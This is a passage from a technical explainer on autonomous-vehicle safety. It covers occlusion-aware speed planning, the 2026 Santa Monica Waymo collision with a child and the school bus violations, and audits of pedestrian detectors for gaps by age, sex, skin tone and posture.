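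Class probabilities can also improve predictions of movement. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two nearly identical prediction models, HAICU and Trajectron++, of which only HAICU uses the probability of every label. On a dataset that includes those probabilities, the best of five predictions was off by an average of 1.36 metres after three seconds for HAICU and 1.54 metres for Trajectron++. The researchers then connected both models to the same planner in nuPlan, a driving simulator with reactive traffic. With predictions eight seconds ahead, the overall driving score was 0.79 for HAICU and 0.55 for Trajectron++.

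HAICU outscored Trajectron++ on nuPlan, but this is weaker evidence for using class probabilities than it appears. nuPlan doesn't supply those probabilities, so HAICU could not use its main advantage, and the researchers attribute its higher score to more realistic estimates of how uncertain each prediction was. A simple model that assumed everyone would keep the same speed and heading scored 0.72, also well above Trajectron++. Neither test measured whether the planner took more care around an object that might be a person.

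Shah and colleagues also tested how a planner performs when predictions are too uncertain or too certain. Multiplying the variance of HAICU's predictions by five lowered the driving score from 0.73 to 0.64. Dividing it by three raised the score to 0.77 and let the car make more progress, but reduced the average time to a possible collision from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds. The margins of error were wide, particularly for the time to collision. Exaggerating uncertainty to be safe may make the car drive worse, which is another reason to keep probabilities accurate and express caution through the harm weights.

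A reviewer can test a system for the Tempe fault without access to its internal probabilities. The reviewer replays a recorded crossing in simulation and changes only the object's label. Three runs label it "pedestrian", "bicycle" and "vehicle" throughout, and a fourth switches among those labels several times a second. The car should slow down in every run, because the object's positions are the same. If the car drives faster when the label keeps changing than when any one label stays fixed, uncertainty about the object's class is still making it less cautious.

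## Slowing down for people the sensors cannot yet see

The Uber car in Tempe detected the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away but failed to classify her correctly. When a child is standing behind a parked van, the sensors detect only the van. The planner's harm weights apply only to detected objects, so the hidden child adds nothing to the score, even if the weight for pedestrians is raised from 1,000 to a million. The threshold rule for uncertain labels doesn't help either, because there is no detected object to label.

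*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three Waymo collisions from 2023 and 2024 in which a larger vehicle blocked the view, including one with a cyclist behind a delivery truck in San Francisco. A planner can slow down for hidden people only if it includes hypothetical ones in its calculation. Some planners assume somebody is behind every obstruction and will step out at the worst moment. Others estimate how likely it is that anyone is there.

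### Assuming the worst

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) bases the safe speed past parked cars on reaction time and stopping distance. A simplified version shows how much depends on the imagined pedestrian. Suppose somebody appears at the edge of a parked car, a sideways distance g from the automated car's path, and moves towards it at speed w. They reach the path after g / w seconds. If the automated car is close enough to get past in that time, they can no longer step in front of it. Otherwise it has to stop, which is always possible if:

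v ≤ 2a × (g / w − t)

Here v is the car's speed, a is its braking deceleration and t is its reaction time. The table uses illustrative values of 7 m/s² for a and 0.3 seconds for t.

| Hidden person | Distance from the car's path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking at 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 35 km/h |
| Child running at 3 m/s | 1.5 m | 10 km/h |
| Child running at 3 m/s | 2.0 m | 18 km/h |
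| Child running at 3 m/s | 0.8 m | None |

Moving half a metre further from the parked cars almost doubles the safe speed for the running child. In the last row, the child reaches the car's path before the brakes come on, so no speed is safe. Even stopping doesn't prevent every collision, because a pedestrian can run into the side of a stationary car, as *On Assumptions* points out.

The "worst case" therefore depends on the designer's assumptions. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) assumes that hidden pedestrians move no faster than 0.84 m/s, a slow walk. In a simulation with a pedestrian between two parked cars, the vehicle had already slowed by 65% when it detected the person. Without the precaution for hidden pedestrians, the vehicle was still at its original speed when it detected the person, and it missed them by 30 centimetres. But if 0.84 m/s were the limit, the formula above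 would allow 75 km/h at a distance of 1.5 metres.

Nyberg and colleagues try to get the protection of a worst-case assumption without the abrupt braking it can cause. Their planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles and keeps only those that avoid a collision if traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area, and that also leave the car able, at the end of each step, to brake to a stop before reaching anything that could be hidden. Of these, it picks the best profile for the case in which nobody emerges.

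They tested the new planner on a simulated car with a target speed of 54 km/h approaching the crest of a hill, where its view ahead fell from 50 to 15 metres. At that speed, the car needs about 25 metres to stop, given its braking limit of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds. A planner that ignored hidden traffic could not stop in time for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. Adding a safety filter, which overrides the planner when a hidden object could cause a collision, made the car brake hard whether or not anything was there. If the road was clear, the car then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The new planner slowed down early, so the filter never had to intervene, and the car stopped in time when there was a vehicle.

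The test had one lane, perfect detection of everything in view and no pedestrians. The guarantee also covers only hidden road users who obey the traffic rules the designer builds in. If those rules keep pedestrians on the pavement between crossings, the guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs out between two cars.

*OcclusionCBF* (2026) includes a hardware test in which one small wheeled robot approached an area hidden from its sensors while another came from behind a wall. A standard safety filter reacted too late, and the robots collided. The occlusion-aware filter steered the first robot away from the hidden area before the other robot was detected.

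### Estimating how likely a hidden person is

A worst-case planner slows down as much at three in the morning as when children are arriving at school. A planner that uses probabilities can treat the two differently. Suppose slowing from 40 to 25 km/h past a row of parked cars takes 3 seconds longer and prevents 0.3 serious injuries for each time a child runs out. If one serious injury counts as much as a million seconds of delay, the result depends on the chance that a child runs out (all figures are illustrative):

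School drop-off, 1 in 10,000: 0.0001 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 30 seconds
Three in the morning, 1 in 100 million: 0.00000001 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 0.003 seconds

Slowing down is worth 30 seconds of delay in the morning and almost none at night, so the car slows only in the morning. The harm weight now affects the decision because the car has a probability to multiply it by.

The hard part is estimating how likely somebody is to emerge from a hidden area. In *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021) estimated this from what the car can see, such as parked cars and other pedestrians. The estimate could also use a map and the time of day to account for school hours or bus timetables. The weakness of this approach is that a person who steps out at an unlikely place gets the least protection.

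In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) show how a planner can use such a probability. They simulated a car approaching an intersection where a parked truck hid pedestrians, who crossed at 1 m/s at random times, typically about 6 seconds apart. Before the tests, they ran many simulations from different starting positions and speeds to calculate the chance of getting through the next 10 seconds without a collision. The controller looks up this chance as the car drives. If the chance is above a target, such as 95%, the car keeps its normal speed. Otherwise, the controller limits acceleration so that the chance rises towards the target.

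The table compares it with a controller that brakes whenever there is any risk and with a planner that prepares for the worst-case pedestrian. Each entry gives the share of 50 runs that had no collision and the average travel time.

| Starting point | Probability-based | Brakes at any risk | Worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m away at 2 m/s | 98%, 26.9 s | 100%, 55.5 s | 94%, 38.3 s |
| 120 m away at 6 m/s | 98%, 23.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 90%, 29.2 s |
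| 60 m away at 2 m/s | 100%, 11.2 s | 98%, 22.6 s | 82%, 27.5 s |

The probability-based controller took 25% to 50% less time than the one that braked at any risk. The safety results are too close to rank these two, since a controller with a true collision rate of 5% would have about an 8% chance of completing 50 runs without a collision. The worst-case planner should not have hit anyone, and Wang and colleagues attribute its collisions to an inaccurate model of how the car moves.

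One collision in 50 would be intolerable on a real street, although the simulated pedestrians stepped out far more often than real ones do. Wang and colleagues chose the distribution of arrival times and gave it to the controller. A real car would have to estimate it, and if the car underestimated how often pedestrians step out by a factor of ten, it would be much less careful than its target requires.

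### Hazards that only earlier caution can avoid

In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether a planner slows down early enough. They add a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to recorded traffic and control when it comes into view. Software then searches up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres for one that avoids a collision. They call a case reactive if a manoeuvre works when started after the road user appears, and anticipatory if only an earlier start works.

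The table shows 61 anticipatory tests with pedestrians. The distance is how far the car typically travelled in 4 seconds when the researchers removed the pedestrian, which measures how much the caution slows the car.

| Planner | Hit the pedestrian | Distance in 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following rules | 100% | 40.9 m |
| Same rules, driving slower | 11.6% | 23.9 m |
| Same rules, imagining hidden road users | 23.7% | 17.1 m |
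| PDM-Closed, which compares candidate paths | 83.8% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver, a learned planner | 73.9% | 45.6 m |

The first planner hit everyone because the researchers timed the pedestrians to collide with a car that follows those rules. When the researchers made the obstructions transparent to its sensors, its collision rate fell to 7.2%, so it could have avoided most of the pedestrians if it had detected them sooner.

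Simply driving slower did better on both measures than planning for hypothetical hidden people. But the slower car achieved a "safe response" in only 6.1% of the tests. In another 82%, it neither hit the pedestrian nor met the standard for success, which excludes runs in which the car arrived late or never came close enough to make a waiting pedestrian start moving. Slower driving therefore probably avoided some collisions by changing the timing, so the 11.6% collision rate overstates how well the car would have done if a pedestrian had stepped out at an equally bad moment.

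Caution learned from examples also slows vehicles down. Adding safe manoeuvres to LatentDriver's training on ordinary driving reduced its collision rate in reactive tests from 78% to 24%. It also reduced the average distance travelled in 8 seconds with no hazard present from 71 to 58 metres.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video from the car and a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left onto 24th Street and was heading north, empty. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly behind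 a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV.

The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the boundary with a 15 mph school zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB's account doesn't give the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone.

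NHTSA (2026) opened investigation PE26001 on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Its notice describes the SUV as double-parked, and mentions other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The difference from the NTSB's later account matters because a planner that models people emerging only from behind parked cars would not slow down for a traffic queue, even though parents may let children out of cars while they wait.

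Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) argued that its technology had made the collision much less severe. According to Waymo, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

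If the model is right, this is a real advantage, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph. A fully attentive driver is also a high standard to compare against, since many drivers outside a school are tired or looking for somewhere to park.

NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children present. The agency also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they obey posted speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

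### What a lower starting speed would have changed

Waymo's comparison assumes both drivers approach the crash site in the same way, so it measures only how well each responds once the girl is visible. It can't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed before then. If Waymo is right that the car responded immediately and braked hard, its earlier speed becomes a more important question, because the car could have done little better after she appeared.

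A simple calculation from Waymo's figures shows how much the starting speed mattered. When a car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its speed falls from v₀ to v₁ according to:

v₀² − v₁² = 2ad

With the same braking distance and deceleration, the right-hand side stays the same, and so does the difference between the squared speeds. In miles per hour:

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253
√253 = 15.9

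If the car had been going slower than about 15.9 mph when it started braking at the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped in 89% of the available distance. The same 2 mph reduction in approach speed would have helped little if the car had been going to hit her at 14 mph, so fast braking and a low approach speed work best together.

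The calculation assumes constant braking from exactly 17 to 6 mph, but Waymo gave both speeds as approximations. If contact happened at 5 mph, the threshold rises to 16.2 mph. The calculation also assumes that the car would have been in the same place when the girl appeared, whatever its speed. A slower car would have reached that place later, and a delay of a few tenths of a second might have let her get across, because she had already crossed most of the car's path when it hit her near the far headlight. A faster car might also have passed before she stepped out. A designer therefore has to judge a speed by its average outcome across all the moments when a child could appear.

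For that reason, 15.9 mph isn't a recommended speed for school streets. If the car had been a metre closer when it began braking at 7 m/s², it would have had to be travelling below about 13.5 mph to stop in time.

Waymo's comparison with a modelled human driver is also limited because a driver can make up for slower reactions by expecting a hazard and slowing down early. The modelled driver hits the girl at 14 mph instead of the Waymo's 6 mph. If both brake equally hard, the driver must have started braking about 0.3 seconds later. With the same delay, a driver who had noticed the crossing guard and the children and already slowed to 13 mph would have hit the girl at about 6 mph, the same speed as the Waymo. Below about 12 mph, they would have stopped in time.

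None of this shows that Waymo's car was careless. It was travelling 8 mph below the limit, perhaps as a deliberate precaution or perhaps because it had recently turned a corner and was still speeding up. Measuring how fast careful drivers pass that queue on school mornings would help to settle whether the car's speed was appropriate.

The NTSB still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation in September 2026. NHTSA's investigation also appeared to be open in early December, as the agency had not announced closing it or upgrading it to the next stage.

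### School buses and school zones

Some laws remove the need to estimate whether a child is hidden. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped, whether or not they can see anyone crossing. The lights mean that children are nearby, and the bus blocks the view, so a car that moves off because the road looks clear defeats the purpose of the rule.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken school bus safety rules. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka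 (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to do so.

Waymo filed a recall in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then set off again before the bus turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo said all affected cars had received new software by 17 November.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the worker answered "No" and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the Waymo would look ordinary compared with the human drivers present, but all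 of them were breaking the law. A safer design would keep the car stopped as long as its own sensors detected a flashing light or an extended arm, since an unnecessary wait would delay it by only a few seconds.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the remedy for 2,895 Waymo vehicles was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix, because many could have happened in the winter. But a citation requires somebody to report the car, and schools close for much of the summer, so the absence of citations is weak evidence that the cars now stop reliably. NHTSA had not announced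 an outcome by early December. In September the NTSB was still investigating the Austin incidents.

School-zone speed limits apply the same caution to a stretch of road at certain times. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones, with links to three videos as evidence. NHTSA (2026) opened a review of the petition, DP26010, on 9 October. The review covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries. Granting the petition would lead to a full investigation, but the agency had not announced a decision by early December.

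The Tesla allegation is easier to check than whether Waymo showed appropriate caution, because it only requires comparing a recorded speed with the posted limit. But obeying the limit is only a minimum. In Santa Monica, the limit rose from 15 to 25 mph at the end of the slower zone, while children were still getting out of cars 40 feet further on. A planner that relied only on mapped speed limits would speed up there. To stay slow, it would also have to take account of the queue, the time of day and the children it could already see.

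## Checking whether all people are detected equally well

A child can stand in full view of a car's cameras and still be missing from the planner's list of objects because the detector failed to find them. Like a child hidden behind a van, this child gets no benefit from a larger harm weight. Suppose a car fails to detect 2% of the children it meets. Each of them has a 30% chance of serious injury, compared with 0.1% for a child it detects (illustrative figures). The average risk per child is:

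0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0070

If a higher harm weight halves the risk to the children the car detects, the average risk to all children falls by 7%, while halving the share of children it misses lowers that average by 43%.

A detector that misses some groups more often than others gives those groups less protection, even if the planner weighs everyone's injuries equally. Detecting this disparity requires comparing miss rates across groups.

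### How to audit a detector

An auditor starts with street images in which annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian. Annotators then label each pedestrian by the characteristic of interest, for example as a child or an adult. Two annotators should do this independently so that the auditor can check how often they agree. Miss rates aren't directly comparable between studies that define the groups differently. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, counted people as children until puberty, while *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) counted everyone up to the age of 16 as children.

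The auditor then calculates the miss rate for each group. A detection usually counts if the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box is at least 50% of the total area the two boxes cover.

The auditor should repeat this at several confidence thresholds, because the gap between groups can change with the threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used four thresholds from 0 to 0.75. The Cascade R-CNN detector missed 1.2% of pedestrians at the lowest threshold and 10.8% at the highest. The gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 0.4 to 4.1 percentage points.

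Next, the auditor checks whether something other than the characteristic explains the gap. If one group appears more often at night or behind parked cars, its miss rate will be higher for that reason alone. To control for this, the auditor compares people in similar light, with similar parts of their bodies hidden.

An auditor should compare children and adults at the same distance as well as at the same size in the image. If a detector needs people to have a certain height in the image, it will find a 1.2-metre child at only two-thirds of the distance at which it finds a 1.8-metre adult. Comparing people whose boxes are the same size would show no gap, because it would match a child 30 metres away with an adult 45 metres away. That comparison helps to explain why a detector misses children, but it hides the danger to them. With the braking figures used earlier for hidden pedestrians (7 m/s²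 after a delay of 0.3 seconds), a car at 72 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop. If it detected the adult at 45 metres and the child at 30 metres, it could stop for the adult but not for the child.

Finally, the auditor needs to report how large the gap is as well as whether it could be due to chance. In a sample as big as the one Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, with 194,909 pedestrians, a gap of half a percentage point between front and side views would be statistically significant. They therefore also calculated Cohen's h, a measure of effect size that doesn't depend on the number of people:

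h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' miss rates. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Significance tests can also overstate the sample size. If one child appears in 30 consecutive frames, the auditor should treat those 30 images as a single case.

### Children and adults

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of real street scenes, one of them recorded entirely at night. Four detectors find many kinds of object and four specialise in pedestrians. The researchers included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, which should have made them easier to detect. They labelled 20,115 of these people as children or adults.

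In the revised version of the study, the detectors missed an average of 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. The widely quoted difference of 20.14% is therefore in percentage points. The detectors missed children 1.85 times as often as adults. Cohen's h is 0.43, close to a medium effect.

Brandão's 2019 audit had found the same pattern in older detectors. All 24 of the best-performing methods missed children more often than adults, on average about 1.4 times as often. The paper gives the average difference as "0.07 percentage points", but this must mean a fraction of 0.07, or 7 percentage points, because a gap as small as 0.07 points could not produce that ratio. The test included only 589 people, 7% of them children, and the photographs were not taken from vehicles.

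The later study is larger but still has only 591 child labels. To check whether this shortage had distorted the result, Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults at random and found nearly the same gap between children's and adults' miss rates. This suggests that the adults' miss rate is reliable, but the children were the same 591 every time, so the test gives little evidence of whether they were typical. The gap was 22.45 percentage points by day and 25.48 at night, but the night-only set contained 68 children. A miss rate based on so few has a margin of error of more than 10 points either way, so the study can't establish that darkness widens the gap.

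The results for rain show why an auditor shouldn't rely on statistical significance alone. Three of the four pedestrian detectors had no significant age gap in the rain, but this may be because the sample was too small to confirm one. Every miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which implies that there were only about 20 of them. The gap for one detector, PRNet, was no longer significant in the rain even though it had widened slightly, from 20.4 to 21.7 percentage points.

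Size probably explains much of the age gap. Children had smaller bounding boxes than adults, and the people the detectors missed had smaller boxes than the people they found. Li and colleagues did not match children with adults by box size or distance, so they can't separate the effect of size from other possible causes, such as unusual postures or a lack of children in the training data. The right remedy depends on the cause.

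A developer also shouldn't choose a detector because it has the smallest gap. Faster R-CNN missed 26% of the children and about 5% of the adults, a gap of 21 points. CSP's gap was only 13 points, but it missed more of both groups, with 50% of the children and 37% of the adults undetected. Brandão similarly noted that the most accurate detector in the 2019 audit had a large age gap but still found more children than the runner-up. An auditor should check a detector's miss rate for the group it misses most often before looking at the gap.

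### Sex and skin tone

The average gap between women and men was much smaller, at 1.19 points. It was 0.09 points by day and 3.37 at night, with the detectors missing women more often. Even at night, Cohen's h is only about 0.07. But in the study's first version, which found a similar night-time gap, all eight detectors missed women more often at night, and the difference was significant for six of them. Low light seems to widen the gap, but the study doesn't show why.

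The figures for skin tone changed far more between versions. The first version, from 2023, reported that the detectors' miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for people with dark skin than for people with light skin. The revised version reported a gap of 0.44 percentage points.

Nearly all of the original gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of 30.71 and 28.03 points. The other six had an average gap of about a quarter of a point. YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed exactly 306 of the 789 people with dark skin (38.78%). Two different detectors are unlikely to miss the same number by chance, so a processing error probably affected the same batch of images for both. The revised results fit this explanation. In dry weather, YOLOX missed 3.5% of people with dark skin and 4.2% of those with light skin, and RetinaNet also detected people with dark skin slightly better.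 The 7.52-point figure should no longer be used as evidence that detectors overlook people with dark skin.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) had already raised the concern. It divided pedestrians in the BDD100K driving dataset into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin types, and tested eight versions of two common detectors. When a detection had to overlap the true box by at least 75%, average precision was 67.1 for lighter skin and 55.9 for darker skin. At the usual threshold of 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4.

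The detectors found both groups almost equally well but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. An inaccurate box can place a person slightly closer to or further from the car's path than they are, which matters less than missing them. Excluding partly hidden people didn't close the gap in box accuracy. At night the gap reversed, but only 15 people with darker skin appeared in the night images.

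Wilson and colleagues reported a sample of 387 people in the lighter group and 100 in the darker one. They cautiously calculated that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 and 4,000 people, respectively. Their findings are compatible with the revised results from Li and colleagues, because Li and colleagues counted any box with an overlap above 50% as a detection. Together, the two studies suggest that camera detectors differ little by skin tone in whether they find people, but may differ in how accurately they locate them.

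### People crossing the road and people with mobility aids

Groups that matter for safety can be defined by posture as well as by demographics. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used recordings from 31 European cities that already included each pedestrian's joint positions and the direction they were facing, so software could sort nearly 195,000 people by posture without anyone judging them by eye.

At a threshold of 0.25, eight detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people facing the car, and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. The average miss rate was 22.5%. Both effects are small (Cohen's h of 0.07 and 0.15). But people crossing in front of a car usually appear from the side, so a small gap here is more worrying than the same gap among people walking along the pavement. The gap remained when the researchers excluded people less than 110 pixels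 tall, so distance alone doesn't explain it.

Detectors also missed people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, by 6.8 percentage points. Many people standing with their legs together are probably at a kerb, about to cross. Hiding part of the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A low wall or the bonnet of a parked car would hide the lower body of someone standing behind it.

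There is less evidence on wheelchair users. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the main driving datasets focus on broad classes such as pedestrian and cyclist, without separating people who use mobility aids. An auditor therefore can't use those labels to calculate how often a system misses people in this group. An older dataset does include wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that it covers only indoor scenes such as hospitals.

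Liu and colleagues recorded more than 28,000 images in a car park in Montreal and trained seven detectors on them. The best overall detector had an average precision of 72.2 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without aids and 8.8 for people with canes. The score for canes is low mostly because the detector confuses cane users with other pedestrians, as a cane is thin and hard to see. A car that labels a cane user "pedestrian" would still brake, though it might predict that they will cross faster than they can.

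These results show that detectors can learn to recognise wheelchair users from suitable examples, but not how often a detector trained on ordinary driving data misses them. The camera was on a 4-metre pole, not a car, and the people in the images were graduate students posing with borrowed equipment.

### From single images to a moving vehicle

All of these audits tested research detectors on individual camera images. A vehicle in use records the same person many times and usually combines several kinds of sensor, so its miss rates should be much lower. The gaps between groups may also shrink, depending on how closely errors are related across images and sensors.

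Suppose a detector misses 45% of children and 25% of adults in any one frame, roughly the rates that Li and colleagues found. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of missing the same child in five frames in a row is 0.45⁵. If errors repeat completely, a child missed in one frame is missed in all of them. The third row of the table shows a case in between, where half of the people missed in one frame are missed in every frame and the other errors are independent.

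| Frames and errors | Children missed | Adults missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 45% | 25% | 1.8 |
| Five frames, independent errors | 1.8% | 0.1% | 19 |
| Five frames, half the errors persistent | 22.7% | 12.5% | 1.8 |
| Five frames, fully correlated errors | 45% | 25% | 1.8 |

Independent errors are by far the best outcome for children, even though they produce a ratio of 19. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to less than 2. At 10 frames per second, the detector would find a child on average only 0.05 seconds later than an adult, and a car at 50 km/h travels 70 centimetres in that time. Persistent errors are much more dangerous, although the ratio stays at 1.8, so an auditor who reports only ratios would rank the cases in the wrong order.

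A detector that misses a child in one frame is more likely to miss them a tenth of a second later, because the child is still wearing the same coat in front of the same hedge. But the child takes up more of the image as the car approaches, which makes them easier to detect. A better audit would follow each person throughout the car's approach and record how far away they were when the car first detected them.

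Different sensors can also fail together. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same scenes and recorded which objects each one found. The camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 50.8%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 29.4% of pedestrians, but the actual figure was 37.1%.

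Part of this overlap occurs because distant people are hard for either sensor to detect. But even within 10 metres, both detectors missed the same 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their errors were independent. The detectors worked separately on single frames, so these are not miss rates for a car on the road. A system that combines the two sensors' data earlier may recognise a person from two signals that are each too weak alone. The comparison also left out radar and did not separate children from adults.

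Adding lidar should reduce detection gaps that appear in the dark, because lidar supplies its own light, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage of being small. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, notes that lidar detectors often do worse on small or partly hidden objects such as pedestrians, because few points land on them. A child two-thirds as tall and two-thirds as wide as an adult gets less than half as many points at the same distance.

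Evidence from vehicles in use is thin. In November 2023 The Intercept reported that, according to internal Cruise documents, the company's robotaxis had trouble recognising children in some conditions and had encountered too few children to estimate the risk well. In one test, according to the same report, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with its side mirror. That would be a failure of prediction or planning, which a detection audit wouldn't reveal. The report is a reason to demand figures from operators, but it doesn't provide a miss rate. The Santa Monica collision doesn't provide one either; Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge.

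Operators could do much of this audit from their own recordings. If a car detected a child at 15 metres, analysts can go back through the recording to find when the child first came into view, and do the same for adults. People the car never detected won't be in its log, so somebody also needs to search a sample of the raw images for them.

### Comparing the remedies

Collecting more images of a group that a detector often misses helps only if a lack of images caused the problem. In the European recordings, the detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent elbows, even though there were three times as many people with straight elbows. Training can also narrow one gap while widening another. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a general detector further on pedestrian images, the gap between people with their legs together and apart fell from 12.6 to 6.8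 points at the highest threshold, but the gap between side and back views rose from 7.7 to 11.5. Brandão noted that collecting images of children also raises privacy problems, and some countries restrict photographing them.

Developers can instead give the existing examples more weight. Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of people with darker skin in the training loss. Average precision for tight boxes rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for that group and from 59.8 to 63.4 for people with lighter skin, so the gap shrank by only about a point. Multiplying the weight by 10 gave lower scores than tripling it. As with any weighted loss, developers would then have to recalibrate the detector's probabilities.

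Li and colleagues suggest adjusting the brightness and contrast of images before the detector processes them. This might narrow the gap between women and men at night. It looks less promising for children, because the age gap was 18.1 points in the images with the highest contrast and 18.3 in those with the lowest.

Lowering the detection threshold is quicker to try because it needs no new training. Reducing it from 0.75 to 0.25 cut the miss rate of one detector, YOLOv12-X, from 51.3% to 18.9%, and the gap between side and back views from 6.6 to 2.8 percentage points, but it also causes more false alarms. A developer can't lower the threshold for children alone, because the software would first have to recognise them as children. The developer could lower it for every pedestrian, or for small objects near schools, and have the vehicle slow slightly for doubtful detections instead of stopping.

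Obstacle detection without labels doesn't depend on the classifier, but it still needs enough lidar points to separate an object from the ground and from noise. If the software discards small clusters of points, it will miss children more often than adults. The audit should cover this detection too, with the same groups and distances.

Driving more slowly is the only one of these remedies that works without improving detection. In the earlier example, the car detected an adult at 45 metres and a child at 30. It can stop for the adult from 83 km/h but for the child only from 67 km/h, so a speed limit based on detecting adults would be too high for children. Slowing down also gives the detector more chances to spot a pedestrian. At 10 frames per second, a car covering the last 30 metres records 36 frames at 30 km/h, compared with 22 at 50 km/h. The extra frames help least when the detector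 keeps missing the same person from one frame to the next.

A developer who finds a gap in detection should first lower speeds wherever the missed group is likely to be, because retraining the detector takes time and may fail. The lower speeds can remain until a new audit shows that retraining has closed the gap.

### Equal treatment and extra care for children

Germany prohibits cars from weighing people's lives by age, while the EU expert group suggested extra caution around young children. Detection gaps increase the tension between these positions. A car that ignores age will treat children and adults identically once it has detected them, but it will still put children at greater risk because it detects them later.

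Extra care can make up for that disadvantage. Suppose a car that passes everyone at 40 km/h exposes each adult to a risk of 1 in a million and each child to 2 in a million (illustrative figures). Slowing down near schools until the child's risk is also 1 in a million gives children the protection adults already have, without treating their lives as worth more. Reducing the child's risk further, to half an adult's, needs a separate argument. Brandão mentions that many ethical theories would give children more protection than other people. Another argument is that small children can't judge traffic or consent to its risks. Someone who thinks everyone should face the same risk could accept the first reduction and reject the second.

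A car can't take extra care around a child it hasn't detected. If the detector misses 44% of children in an image and labels a fifth of the others as adults (an illustrative share), only 45% would get the extra care. The children it misses, who are in the most danger, would get none. A rule that depends on recognising age would also give the software an age estimate that it must not use in an unavoidable accident.

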